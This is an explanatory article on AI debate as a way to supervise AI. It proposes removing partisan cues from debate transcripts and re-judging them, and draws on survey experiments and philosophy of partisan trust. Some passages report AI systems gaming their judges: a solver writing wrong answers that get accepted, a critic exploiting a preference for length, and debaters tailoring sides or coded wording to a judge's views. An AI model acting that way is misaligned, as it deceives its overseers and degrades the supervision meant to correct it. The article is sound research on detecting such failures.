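# Removing identity cues from AI debate transcripts and judging them again

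## AI debate, identity cues and the re-judging test

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a language model (an "AI judge"), and usually knows less than the debaters. The hope is that a judge who couldn't have worked out the answer alone can still tell which side's case withstood the other side's objections.

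*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original rules. Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow the argument about passports without having thought of it first.

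The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If the claim holds, developers can reward debaters simply for winning, and honest argument will be the best way to win. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether it holds in a given setting. In their own small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only those pixels. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater chose them.

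Developers now train language models through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Since debaters learn whatever helps them win, they would probably also learn to sound like members of the judge's own party if the judge favoured such arguments.

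### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could catch the critic's trick because they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A verdict on whether a government should tax inheritances can't be checked this way, because the question has no answer to look up.

Irving and Askell (2019) warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people most want debate for questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether debate worked. They also worried that debate might amplify a judge's failings. If a judge gladly accepts statements that confirm a prejudice, the debates could become more prejudiced than the judge, and an AI system might learn to phrase policy arguments in "coded racial language" because that makes them more persuasive.

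A hiring experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan offers a partial way to check judgments when the right answer is unknown. They answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some under White-sounding names and some under African American-sounding ones, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't decide it.

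The re-judging test applies the same reasoning to a debate transcript. An experimenter rewrites the transcript to remove signs of political loyalty, has other judges pick a winner from the edited version, and compares the verdicts. Nobody needs to know who should win the debate on inheritance. If the winner changes after the party names are removed, the change needs explaining. Prejudice is one possible explanation, but a party name can also give judges accurate information about reliability.

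### Does the verdict depend on who is judging?

The re-judging test is useful only if judges' loyalties influence their verdicts, and the evidence for this from debate experiments is mixed.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge read a factual claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do, and marked it true or false. The judge then went through three rounds of debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the chance to question both, and marked the claim again. Experts had already established the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles. For comparison, the judges also had sessions with a single AI adviser that argued for a random side.

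| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate, so on debate alone, prior belief made almost no difference to accuracy. The abstract's less equal figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the advantage of debate over the single adviser. The mainstream figure is large mostly because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate.

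That is good news for debate, but it doesn't settle the matter for questions of value. Two groups can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts. For example, each can get 70% of claims right while one group's mistakes all exaggerate the danger of the virus and the other's all play it down. These claims also had factual answers, which made the groups more likely to agree. Judges have no comparable answer to converge on when they weigh a family's claim to its property against equality of opportunity.

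Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions without an answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. They started with 300, asked four language models for their own view on each, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer after rewording. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's earlier answer, and let the model choose which side to argue. In one case, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution faced a judge who favored vigilante justice. The models abandoned their earlier answers far more often with such a description than without one (p < 0.0001).

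AI debaters will pick a side to suit the audience, so they probably pick words to suit it too. This finding applies only to debaters, because the experimenters showed the audience description only to them and told the actual judge, a smaller model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective. That judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on the same question, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. Perhaps they did, but some of the questions were also easy. One asks whether a courtroom judge should take a bribe, and consistently voting against that isn't a worrying bias.

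A later experiment by much the same team concerns judges more directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about a technical subject, then had it judge debates on that subject. When the belief was true, the judge's accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debate to 93.4% after. It fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false, so the same arguments left the two sets of verdicts slightly further apart.

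That result should be read with caution. The judge was instructed to hold the belief, so its failure to change its answer may partly reflect instruction-following. Another AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, started from the false belief and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% correct. Human judges in the same project improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. These results suggest that some AI judges keep whatever view they start with, and that people can change their views considerably when the question is factual. The re-judging test changes the political signals in the transcript while leaving the arguments alone, which none of these experiments did.

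### Identity cues and the position

An identity cue is anything in a transcript that shows the judge which political or social group a speaker or an argument belongs to. The plainest kind is a source label, which explicitly identifies the speaker or a cited source, for example by party, news outlet or nationality. A partisan marker is a word or phrase used mostly by one political side. For example, American opponents of the estate tax, the federal tax on large inheritances, call it the "death tax". In-group language, such as "folks like us", signals shared membership or shared values without naming any group.

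The position, meaning the answer the debater defends, has to stay in the transcript because the judge would have nothing to decide without it. But it is also a strong hint about who is speaking. Someone who reads a case for abolishing the estate tax may well guess that the speaker is a Republican, however neutral the wording. Correctly guessing a debater's identity from a cleaned transcript is called re-identification, and it limits what rewriting can achieve.

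Here is an invented turn from a debate on whether Congress should abolish the estate tax:

> As Republican senators keep pointing out, the death tax can force heirs to sell a family farm to pay the bill. Folks like us know that what parents build belongs to their children. The family already paid income tax on that money, and taxing it again is unfair. Congress should abolish the death tax.

And here is the same turn in a cleaned transcript, the version that removes the identity cues and keeps the arguments:

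> As some senators keep pointing out, the estate tax can force heirs to sell a family farm to pay the bill. What parents build belongs to their children. The family already paid income tax on that money, and taxing it again is unfair. Congress should abolish the estate tax.

| Original wording | Cleaned wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Republican senators" | "some senators" | Source label |
| "the death tax" (twice) | "the estate tax" | Partisan marker |
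| "Folks like us know that" | (deleted) | In-group language |
| "Congress should abolish" | (unchanged) | Position |

The rewrite keeps the farm, the complaint about paying twice and the conclusion, but these few edits change more than the identity cues. "Some senators" is vaguer than "Republican senators" and may suggest that not many agree. Cutting "Folks like us know that" leaves a blunter sentence, which a judge might find more confident or just ruder. These extra changes are rewrite error. It is also debatable whether the rewriter should have kept the family farm. It is the debater's evidence, but it also obviously appeals to rural voters. A stricter rewriter might have written "a family business", which would have changed the argument.

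### The steps of the test

1. Collect the transcripts. The experimenter gathers AI debates on questions of value and keeps the order of speakers the same in both versions. Order matters: when debaters spoke in turn, Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that the judge leaned towards whoever spoke second. The transcripts also need to have cues in them, which isn't a given. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment relied mostly on conflicting evidence and, as Rahman and colleagues found, rarely tried to build rapport. Debaters who know something about the judge, or who have trained against partisan judges, are probably a better source.

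2. Mark the cues. A person or a language model goes through each transcript and labels every cue by kind. The hard part is telling a cue from the subject matter, since a debate about party funding has to mention parties. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) has a coding scheme that helps here. It is for chats in which people discuss a tweet and write a note on it together. Coders give one score for how much the participants talk about parties and partisan actors, and a separate score for how far they reveal their own or their partner's political identity. A chat can score high on talk of parties and zero on identity. Someone marking a debate has to draw much the same line, and also has to catch labels on the sources that debaters cite.

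3. Rewrite. A language model replaces or deletes the marked cues and leaves the rest alone. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), an experiment with partisan headlines, has rules that an experimenter could borrow: add, drop and reorder no facts, keep legitimate criticism, make at most two edits to a sentence unless more are strictly necessary, and leave no doubt whether an outcome is good or bad. Those rules let the model tone down emotion, however, and the re-judging test can't allow that. One headline there, "None of us are safe from a lawless White House", turned into a sentence about growing concerns over unlawful actions. The in-group "us" has gone, but so has the claim that anybody is in danger.

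4. Check the result. People who had no part in the rewriting compare the versions and look for lost arguments, new claims and leftover cues. For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), human annotators compared 100 reworked messages from the website Debate.org with the originals. They judged that 93% kept the stance, the argument and the supporting information and added no new claim. That is a good rate for single messages and a less comfortable one for whole debates. If each turn in a six-turn debate had a 93% chance of coming through intact, independently of the others, only about 65% of debates would come through with no damaged turn. The experimenter has to repair or discard the rest, and should check whether one side's turns suffer more often.

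5. Judge both versions with separate judges. Someone who had read the original would recognise the arguments in the cleaned version and might guess the purpose of the experiment. So the experimenter assigns judges to one version or the other at random, which gives both groups roughly the same mix of politics. With an AI judge, a fresh conversation for each transcript does the job. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge one AI debate each about a detective story, and found that changes in how one side presented its case shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

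6. Compare. The verdict gap is the rate at which judges choose a given side on the original transcripts minus the rate on the cleaned ones. If 58% favour abolishing the estate tax after reading the originals and 50% after reading the cleaned versions, the gap is eight points. It pays to record the judges' own politics as well. "Republican senators" may win over some Republican judges and put off just as many Democratic ones, and then the overall gap is zero even though the label changed a lot of verdicts. The experimenter also needs plenty of judges. If each person judges one debate and verdicts split about evenly, it takes roughly 770 people per version to pin the gap down to within five points either way, and more if debates differ much among themselves.

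No published study appears to have run all six steps on AI debates about values, but some have run parts of the test, and a few come close to all of it. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), the experimenters hid which AI agent had written each response in a debate, so that no agent would defer to a response or overrate it because of its author. The hidden identities were those of the agents themselves, rather than of parties or social groups. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses nearly the right design but varies emotion instead of identity cues. A language model rephrased English and German arguments, some from political debates, to make them more or less emotional while keeping their meaning, and the researchers compared how convincing the two versions were.

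## What the difference between the two verdicts measures

Call one side of a debate A. It is tempting to read A's verdict gap, such as the eight points for abolition in the estate tax example, as political bias, but the gap has other things in it:

> verdict gap = identity effect + evidence effect + effect of rewrite error + chance

The identity effect is the part of the difference due to judges favouring or penalising a group as such, as when a judge backs whatever Republicans back. The evidence effect is the part due to what a reasonable judge can learn about reliability, meaning or shared values from a cue. Rewrite error is the part due to the rewriter's other changes, such as a blunter tone or a vaguer claim. Chance is the part due to which judges happened to read which version.

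Adding judges reduces only the random error in the gap. With 770 judges per version, an experimenter knows the gap to within five points but still doesn't know what produced it. Its causes can also cancel out. If the cues win A six points, and the rewriter accidentally improves A's prose enough to win back six points when they are removed, the gap is zero even though the cues affected the verdict.

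Adding up the parts also assumes that they don't affect each other, and often they do. Suppose a debater says that taxes should be "fair to families". Without a label, a judge can't tell whether this means lower taxes on inheritances or higher ones to pay for childcare. A Republican label clears that up, and it also pleases judges who like Republicans. Now imagine an experimenter who could switch the clearer meaning and the party loyalty on and off separately, with these invented results for the debater's share of verdicts:

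| | Loyalty off | Loyalty on |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 50% | 54% |
| Meaning clear | 52% | 62% |

The label adds 12 points, from 50% to 62%. If loyalty is added first, while the meaning is still unclear, it contributes four points and clarifying the meaning contributes eight. If the meaning is clarified first, that contributes two points and loyalty contributes ten, because loyal judges help a debater more once they know what they are supposed to support. The identity effect is therefore four or ten points, depending on the order. Averaging the two gives seven, but that is only a convention. A real experimenter sees only the 50% and the 62%, because anyone who reads the label learns the meaning and the party together.

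### How an unbiased judge can produce a gap

Suppose a judge wants to know whether A's answer is the one they would accept after thinking the question through with all the facts. Before the debate, they put the odds at 1 to 1. A's argument doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The transcript also has a source label, and the judge has found that sources of this kind back the better answer 1.5 times as often as the worse one. That raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The label makes the judge eight percentage points more confident in A, even though the judge is not prejudiced and has calculated correctly.

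A judge who always picks the likelier side picks A at both 67% and 75%, so the label doesn't change that judge's verdict. The gap appears when judges start with different probabilities for A. If those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, A wins every judge who started above 33% with the argument alone, which is two thirds of them. With the label added, A wins every judge who started above 25%, or three quarters. The verdict gap is again about eight points, all of it due to the evidence effect.

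The multiplier of 1.5 needs defending, however, because it should count only what the judge doesn't already know. A judge who has guessed from the case for abolition that its sources are Republican learns little from a label confirming it, so the multiplier should be close to 1. It should also be close to 1 when the judge can check the argument completely without help.

Real readers sometimes give party labels far more weight than this. *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* (Millar, 2023) describes an experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus in which people read a strong argument on one side of a policy and a clearly weak one on the other. Without party labels, opinion moved towards the strongly argued side. When people learned that their own party in Congress backed the weakly argued side and the other party opposed it, opinion moved towards the weakly argued side instead. If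 the strong argument had doubled the odds in favour of its side, the party label must have more than halved them. However, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) later found that partisans still respond to arguments their own leader opposes.

### What a party label can be evidence of

Even when a question has no answer key, a source can be more or less reliable about facts. Debates about values include many factual claims, and a judge who can't check how many heirs really sell the farm may reasonably care whether the number came from tax officials or a campaign group. Labels also help the judge work out what a phrase like "fair to families" means.

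Shared values are the difficult case. Rini (2017) argued in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that a good reasoner can place some trust in their own party. Someone who learns that a speaker belongs to their party learns that they share many values. The speaker therefore "tends to get normative questions right (by my normative lights)" and has earned more trust on such questions than a stranger. For example, if a judge has never thought about inheritance tax, but senators who share the judge's values have thought about it and want it abolished, their position is a clue to what those values imply.

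In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip objects that finding a source unreliable "by my lights" isn't enough to make discounting it reasonable. A racist who ignores what Black people say also finds them unreliable by the racist's own lights, and few would call that reasonable. The same objection applies to the re-judging test. A judge may sincerely believe that the other party's politicians are all liars, but that sincerity doesn't move the resulting votes from the identity effect to the evidence effect. Someone has to decide whether the belief is reasonable, and counting verdicts can't settle that.

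Worsnip's other objection concerns facts. Rini extends the argument to political news, arguing that choosing what to report involves judging what matters. Worsnip replies that a source can be very good at spotting what would matter if it were true but bad at finding out whether it is true. *Echoes of covid misinformation* (Levy 2021) partly answers this by arguing that many questions that look factual are "normatively inflected". For instance, a conservative may reasonably suspect that a liberal's politics get in the way of weighing the evidence on climate change.

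Millar accepts this but argues that people still give party affiliation far too much weight. On the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, a conservative has some reason to trust the television host Tucker Carlson a little more, and Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist during the pandemic, a little less. That is far from enough reason to trust Carlson over Fauci, because only Fauci has any training in the subject. Levy also holds that people are less likely to mislead their own side. Millar replies that a public statement reaches both parties, so a scientist who wanted to fool Republicans would have to fool Democrats too. This reply is weaker for a debate before a single judge whose politics the debater knows, since the debater can write for that judge alone.

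A deeper worry is where the shared values come from. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, separates two reasons for believing in a $15 minimum wage because Senator Bernie Sanders does. One is that Sanders shares the believer's values and has studied the economics, so he can work out which policy serves those values. The other is that Sanders knows better what is right, which is much harder to justify. The defence of party trust depends on the first reason, and so on people having their values before they take their party's word. Woodard cites evidence that it often goes the other way. Among Americans whose position on an issue did not match their party, 53% of the cases ended with the person changing position and 28% with the person changing party. If a judge's values came from the party to begin with, their match with the party's values is little reason to trust it. Woodard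 admits that the research is mostly American and that a minority of voters do choose a party for its programme.

The critics seem right that party usually gets too much weight, but none of them shows that listeners should ignore it. Millar says outright that if two speakers are otherwise alike, a discerning listener will trust the one from their own party somewhat more. So only a small gap between the two verdicts is easy to defend as the result of treating party as evidence.

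These philosophers all have in mind speakers who hold the values they express, but an AI debater usually argues whichever side it is given. When it writes "Folks like us know that what parents build belongs to their children", it doesn't belong to the group it claims to, and a judge who knows this should leave the odds roughly unchanged. A label such as "Republican senators" refers to real people whose support might be informative. A gap between the verdicts is therefore much harder to justify if it comes from in-group language than if it comes from source labels. This is a good reason to make one cleaned version without the labels and another without the in-group language, and to compare each with the original.

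### Information equivalence

A Republican judge who changes sides when the word "Republican" disappears may have wanted to agree with Republicans whatever the truth, or may have thought that Republicans are usually right. Millar notes that most experiments on party influence fit both explanations equally well, and that even one designed to distinguish them failed to do so. The text used in that experiment was meant to make Republicans worry about their group's unity, but it also reminded them that Republicans tend to agree with one another, which could count as evidence.

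Survey researchers have met this problem in a more general form. They describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail at random, and treat any difference in the answers as the effect of that detail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that this works only if the detail doesn't change what people believe about the rest of the situation. They call the condition information equivalence. Let Z be the version a person i reads and B the person's beliefs about the background. The condition is then

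> B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every person i

If this assumption fails, the measured effect may be unrelated to the effect the researcher wanted to measure. It should fail often, because people know which things tend to occur together. Dafoe and colleagues model the reader as a "realistic Bayesian", someone whose background knowledge is roughly accurate and who updates on every new detail. When such a reader learns that a country is a democracy, they will also think it more likely to be rich and in Europe.

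In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans. Everyone read about a country that was six months from building a nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it wasn't. They all said whether they would support using force against it and answered questions about ten of its other features, including its region, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that nobody would treat the features as results of democracy. In the basic version, one sentence said either that the country was a democracy and would stay one, or that it wasn't and showed no sign of becoming one. That sentence shifted beliefs about all ten features.

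The researchers then compared three remedies.

- *Asking people to think abstractly.* Some participants read that the situation was general and not about any particular country. Their beliefs shifted just as much.
- *Filling in the background.* Another version of the story gave details of the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This reduced the differences on those points and on closely related ones, but hardly ever removed them. Beliefs about religion, race and oil still shifted.
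- *Making the detail an accident.* In a third version, an army officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Some people read that the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over. Others read that it hit the shoulder and democracy survived. Where a bullet lands has nothing to do with a country's oil, and most of the differences became much smaller.

The remedies didn't change the conclusion here. In every version, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the story with the bullet. A failure of information equivalence is a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

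People also have to find the accident convincing. In another of their experiments, a firm gave out free childcare places by lottery, and winners and losers still formed different beliefs about the firm. Perhaps the winners assumed there were plenty of places, and the losers thought the lottery was a publicity stunt.

Names have the same problem as the sentence about democracy. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of each applicant as a worker reduced the differences in what people believed about the applicants' work experience and criminal record, among other things. People still differed by name in whether they thought the applicant had grown up poor or would soon have another child. So even with the assessment, the response to "Latoya" mixed a response to race with guesses about her life.

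Like adding a label, deleting one changes what the judge infers. A judge who reads "some senators" still guesses their number, party and motive, and may also wonder why the debater was so vague. If a developer only wants to know whether verdicts depend on labels, for whatever reason, information equivalence doesn't matter, because the judge's guesses are part of the effect being measured. It does matter if someone attributes the whole gap between the verdicts to prejudice, since some of the gap may come from those guesses.

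The three remedies carry over to debates quite well. Telling judges to ignore who is speaking resembles asking them to think abstractly, and there is little reason to expect it to work better. Filling in the background would mean adding the same facts to both versions, for example that the senators' figures came from official tax records, which should shrink the evidence effect on the points those facts cover. The accident remedy is the most promising. An experimenter could ask a Republican group and a Democratic group to sign the same argument, toss a coin to decide whose name appears on it, and tell the judges about the coin. The name is then no evidence of the text's quality, so any remaining effect looks much more like the identity effect. But few Democratic groups would sign a case for abolishing the estate tax, so this would work only for debates where both signatures are believable.

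It also helps to ask judges, after the verdict, how honest and well informed they thought the sources were. If their answers are the same for both versions, the identity cues probably had little effect as evidence of reliability. If the answers differ, the result is harder to interpret, because a low opinion of the other party's honesty may itself be the prejudice.

### Isolating one part of a text

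The problems described so far would arise even with a perfect rewriter. The texts themselves have a separate problem, which would remain even if readers never filled in missing information.

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer study latent treatments, which are features of a text, such as tone or negativity, that a researcher can change only by changing the words. Assigning readers to texts at random makes the groups of readers alike, but the texts may still differ in other ways that affect readers. A reader's response can be written as Y(Z, B), where Z is the feature of interest and B now stands for everything else in the text that affects readers. Editing the text to change Z risks changing B as well.

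Researchers must then assume that whatever else changed along with the feature had no effect on the response ("no aliasing") and that the feature would have the same effect in other texts ("no interaction"). Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text experiments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% were open to aliasing, and 97% used only one text per condition, so their results might not carry over to other wordings.

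Rewrite error is the same problem as aliasing. Changing "Republican senators" to "some senators" removes the party but also makes the phrase less precise, and the verdicts can't show which change mattered. Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to use many versions of each text. For a debate, several rewriters could each clean the transcript, since they probably won't all make the same mistakes. A placebo rewrite, in which the same model rewrites the transcript but keeps the cues, helps with mistakes the rewriters share.

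A researcher could also skip the rewriting and compare debates that happen to contain the phrase "death tax" with debates that don't. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, explain what goes wrong. The comparison gives the natural effect of the phrase, which includes the effect of everything that tends to come with it, such as family farms and angry adjectives. They define the isolated effect as the average of

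> Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

where 1 and 0 mean that the feature is present or absent, and c is the rest of the text. The important condition is that c must come from the same mix of texts in both cases. The re-judging test tries to meet it by editing, since each cleaned transcript keeps the rest of its own original.

The measured effect depends on the mix of debates it is averaged over, and the test sets that mix automatically. Removal can only change transcripts that had cues, so the test measures the effect of cues in those transcripts. Lin and colleagues call this an effect "on the treated", a term from medical trials. Suppose 40% of a collection of debates contain cues and the gap among them is ten points. The gap over the whole collection is then four points, and someone who reports only that figure is mostly reporting how rare cues are. Neither figure can be used to predict what would happen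 if a debater added party labels to the other 60%. Those may be debates on assisted dying or animal testing, where a party name would have a quite different effect or just be confusing. The debates without cues can still serve as a check, because any change in their verdicts after a model "cleans" them comes from rewriting errors or chance.

Lin and colleagues also show how hard it is to estimate a feature's effect without rewriting the texts. Their method needs a numerical summary of the rest of each text so that it can compare texts that are otherwise similar. A crude summary leaves out things that affect readers. A very detailed one may predict almost perfectly whether the feature is present, which leaves no comparable texts without it. In a test on Amazon reviews where the true effect was known, their estimates became more accurate as they accounted for more features of the text, from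 two up to nine. They also compared estimates from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial, but every estimate was so uncertain that its range included both the trial's result and no effect.

Political debates look like an especially bad case for this method. "Death tax" appears almost entirely in arguments for abolishing the tax, so there are hardly any otherwise similar texts to compare. A rewriter has the advantage of being able to write the missing text, though it introduces rewrite error.

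Lin and colleagues' way of handling what their summaries leave out would be useful for rewriting as well. They calculate a limit on the bias,

> bias² ≤ σ² ν² C_Y² C_D²

where σ² is how badly the summary predicts readers' responses and ν² grows as comparable texts become scarce. The researcher sets the other two numbers, which stand for how strongly the omitted features could affect the response (C_Y) and how closely they could go along with the feature of interest (C_D). The researcher can then raise C_Y and C_D until the estimate might have the wrong sign, and ask whether any omission could plausibly be that serious. Someone with an eight-point verdict gap can ask the same about rewrite error: would a slightly vaguer phrase really cost a debater eight points?

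A newer method may suit AI debate better. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) have a language model produce the texts for the experiment. The summary of each text can then come from the model's internal representation of it, so nobody has to guess which features to record. Language models already write the transcripts in AI debate, and usually the cleaned versions too. The method requires access to the internal representations, which experimenters have for open-weight models but generally not for models that a company offers only as a service.

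### When the gap is zero

Here is an invented result in which A's transcripts are full of left-wing cues, and equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning judges read each version:

| Judges | Choose A on originals | Choose A on cleaned | Verdict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Right-leaning | 35% | 45% | −10 points |
| All | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 |

The pooled gap, or net shift, is zero, although A gained ten points from the cues among left-leaning judges and lost ten among right-leaning ones. These opposite effects show up in the difference between the two groups, which fell from 35 points on the original transcripts to 15 on the cleaned versions. The net shift is also zero partly because of the mix of judges who happened to take part. If 60% of them had been left-leaning, the same behaviour would have produced a net shift of two points in A's favour.

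For someone worried about partisan judging, the between-group distance is usually the number to look at, but estimating it precisely takes more data. With 770 judges per version, split equally by politics, the 20-point fall in that distance has a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes roughly four times as many judges.

The 15 points that remain may be honest disagreement about values, or judges may have guessed A's politics from its position. The 20 points that disappeared aren't necessarily prejudice. If Rini is right, left-leaning judges have some reason to trust left-leaning sources and right-leaning judges have less, so even reasonable judges would move closer together when the labels are removed.

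Bad rewriting can produce nearly the same result. If the cleaned transcripts were so garbled that half the judges in each group guessed, left-leaning judges would choose A 60% of the time and right-leaning judges 42.5%. The distance would fall from 35 points to 17.5 even if removing the cues had no effect. Half is an extreme figure, but even modest confusion pulls both groups towards 50%. A few questions to check that judges understood the arguments would detect most of this confusion.

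A third measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the same judge gives different verdicts on the two versions. An experiment that shows each judge only one version can't measure it directly. The percentages in the table imply only that between 10% and 75% of judges would have decided differently on the other version.

An AI judge can read both versions of a transcript in separate conversations, so we can see whether its verdict changes. Removing the identity cues may not be what caused a change, however, because many AI judges, like the one in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, don't always give the same verdict on the same question.

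Suppose an AI judge chooses A on 70% of its readings of an original transcript and on 60% of its readings of the cleaned version. If each reading is independent, one reading of each version will give different verdicts 46% of the time. But two readings of the same text also disagree, 42% of the time for the original and 48% for the cleaned version, an average of 45%. The cleaning therefore accounts for only one percentage point of the disagreement. In general, if the judge chooses A with probability p on the original and q on the cleaned version, the disagreement above this average is (p − q)², which here is 0.1², or 0.01.

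Squaring keeps the excess positive whichever way a verdict moves, so averaging it over many transcripts can reveal cues that helped A in some debates and hurt it in others, which the net shift would miss. With human judges, the baseline has to come from other people who read the same version twice, since rereading the same text can change someone's mind.

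## Experiments that change or hide the speaker with human readers

The simplest way to test whether people respond to a speaker's identity is to keep the text the same and change the name attached to it. Psychologists and political scientists have done this for decades, mostly by changing which party is said to support a policy. Their experiments didn't involve AI debates, but they give some idea of how much an identity cue can sway a human judge and when it has little effect.

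### Party labels on welfare and health care

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave 79 strongly liberal or strongly conservative American students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan, which paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and little else. Both were more extreme than almost any real programme. The students also read either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

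Support depended mainly on which party backed the plan, and whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on liberals or conservatives. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberal students' average support was 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did.

The students did have their own views about welfare. In a second study, liberals who saw no party label preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When the plans had labels, liberals preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20. The labels swayed students who knew a lot about welfare as much as those who knew little.

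Cohen found no sign that people stop reading once they see which side their party is on. In a third study, conservative students who saw labels remembered about as many details of the plans, and listed about as many thoughts on them, as students who saw none. In a fourth study, the label did change what readers assumed about a policy. Liberal students read about a job-training scheme, and some also read that Democrats opposed it. Those students more often assumed that the scheme offered menial work or the minimum wage, while the others more often assumed good wages and useful training. The students then wrote editorials that they believed would reach real policymakers. Of those who saw no label, 76% wrote in favour of the scheme, while 71% of those who saw the label wrote against it.

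Cohen reports the most useful finding for debate in a footnote. He had written two versions of the case for the job-training scheme, one with vague appeals to economic and ethical principles and one with scientific evidence that the scheme worked. Students who learned that Democrats opposed the scheme rated the vague arguments as weak, while students without this label rated them as strong. Both groups gave the scientific evidence equally high ratings, but the label still turned students who had read it against the scheme as much as it did those who had read the vague arguments.

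So the question an experimenter asks debate judges probably matters a lot. Asking which debater argued better may produce a much smaller verdict gap than asking which answer they now favour, at least when the arguments are concrete. But debates about values contain many vague appeals to principle, and for those, even the ratings of the arguments shifted.

Asking judges whether a label swayed them isn't much use. The students in the first study rated the details of the plan as a major influence on their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a minor one (3.25). In the later studies, students who had seen party labels didn't rate their party's influence reliably higher than students who hadn't. But they expected party to influence other people, especially their political opponents.

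There are good reasons to expect smaller effects in a debate than in these studies. The students were few and unusually partisan, and in the early studies the text wasn't quite the same for every reader, because each label came with invented quotes from politicians. Cohen checked this by running a version without the quotes, in which 29 liberals read about the generous plan and some were also told that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 5.20 without the label and 4.07 with it. This drop is large, but smaller than the drop from 4.75 to 3.20 for the same plan when the label came with quotes. With so few students, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

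The other reason is that most of the labels were surprising. Here is liberal students' average support, with the labelled figures from the first study and the unlabelled ones from the second:

| Plan | No label | Democrats back it | Republicans back it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 4.75 | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Harsh | 3.31 | 5.70 | 2.55 |

The party label moved support by 0.47 and 0.76 points when it fitted the plan (Democrats behind the generous one or Republicans behind the harsh one), and by 1.00 and 2.39 points when it didn't. This comparison is rough, because it mixes two groups of students and because people who already like a plan have less room to move up the scale. Still, an AI debater arguing for abolishing the estate tax will normally cite Republicans, whom one would expect to favour abolition. Most labels in debates fit the position like this, so their effects should be nearer the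 smaller figures.

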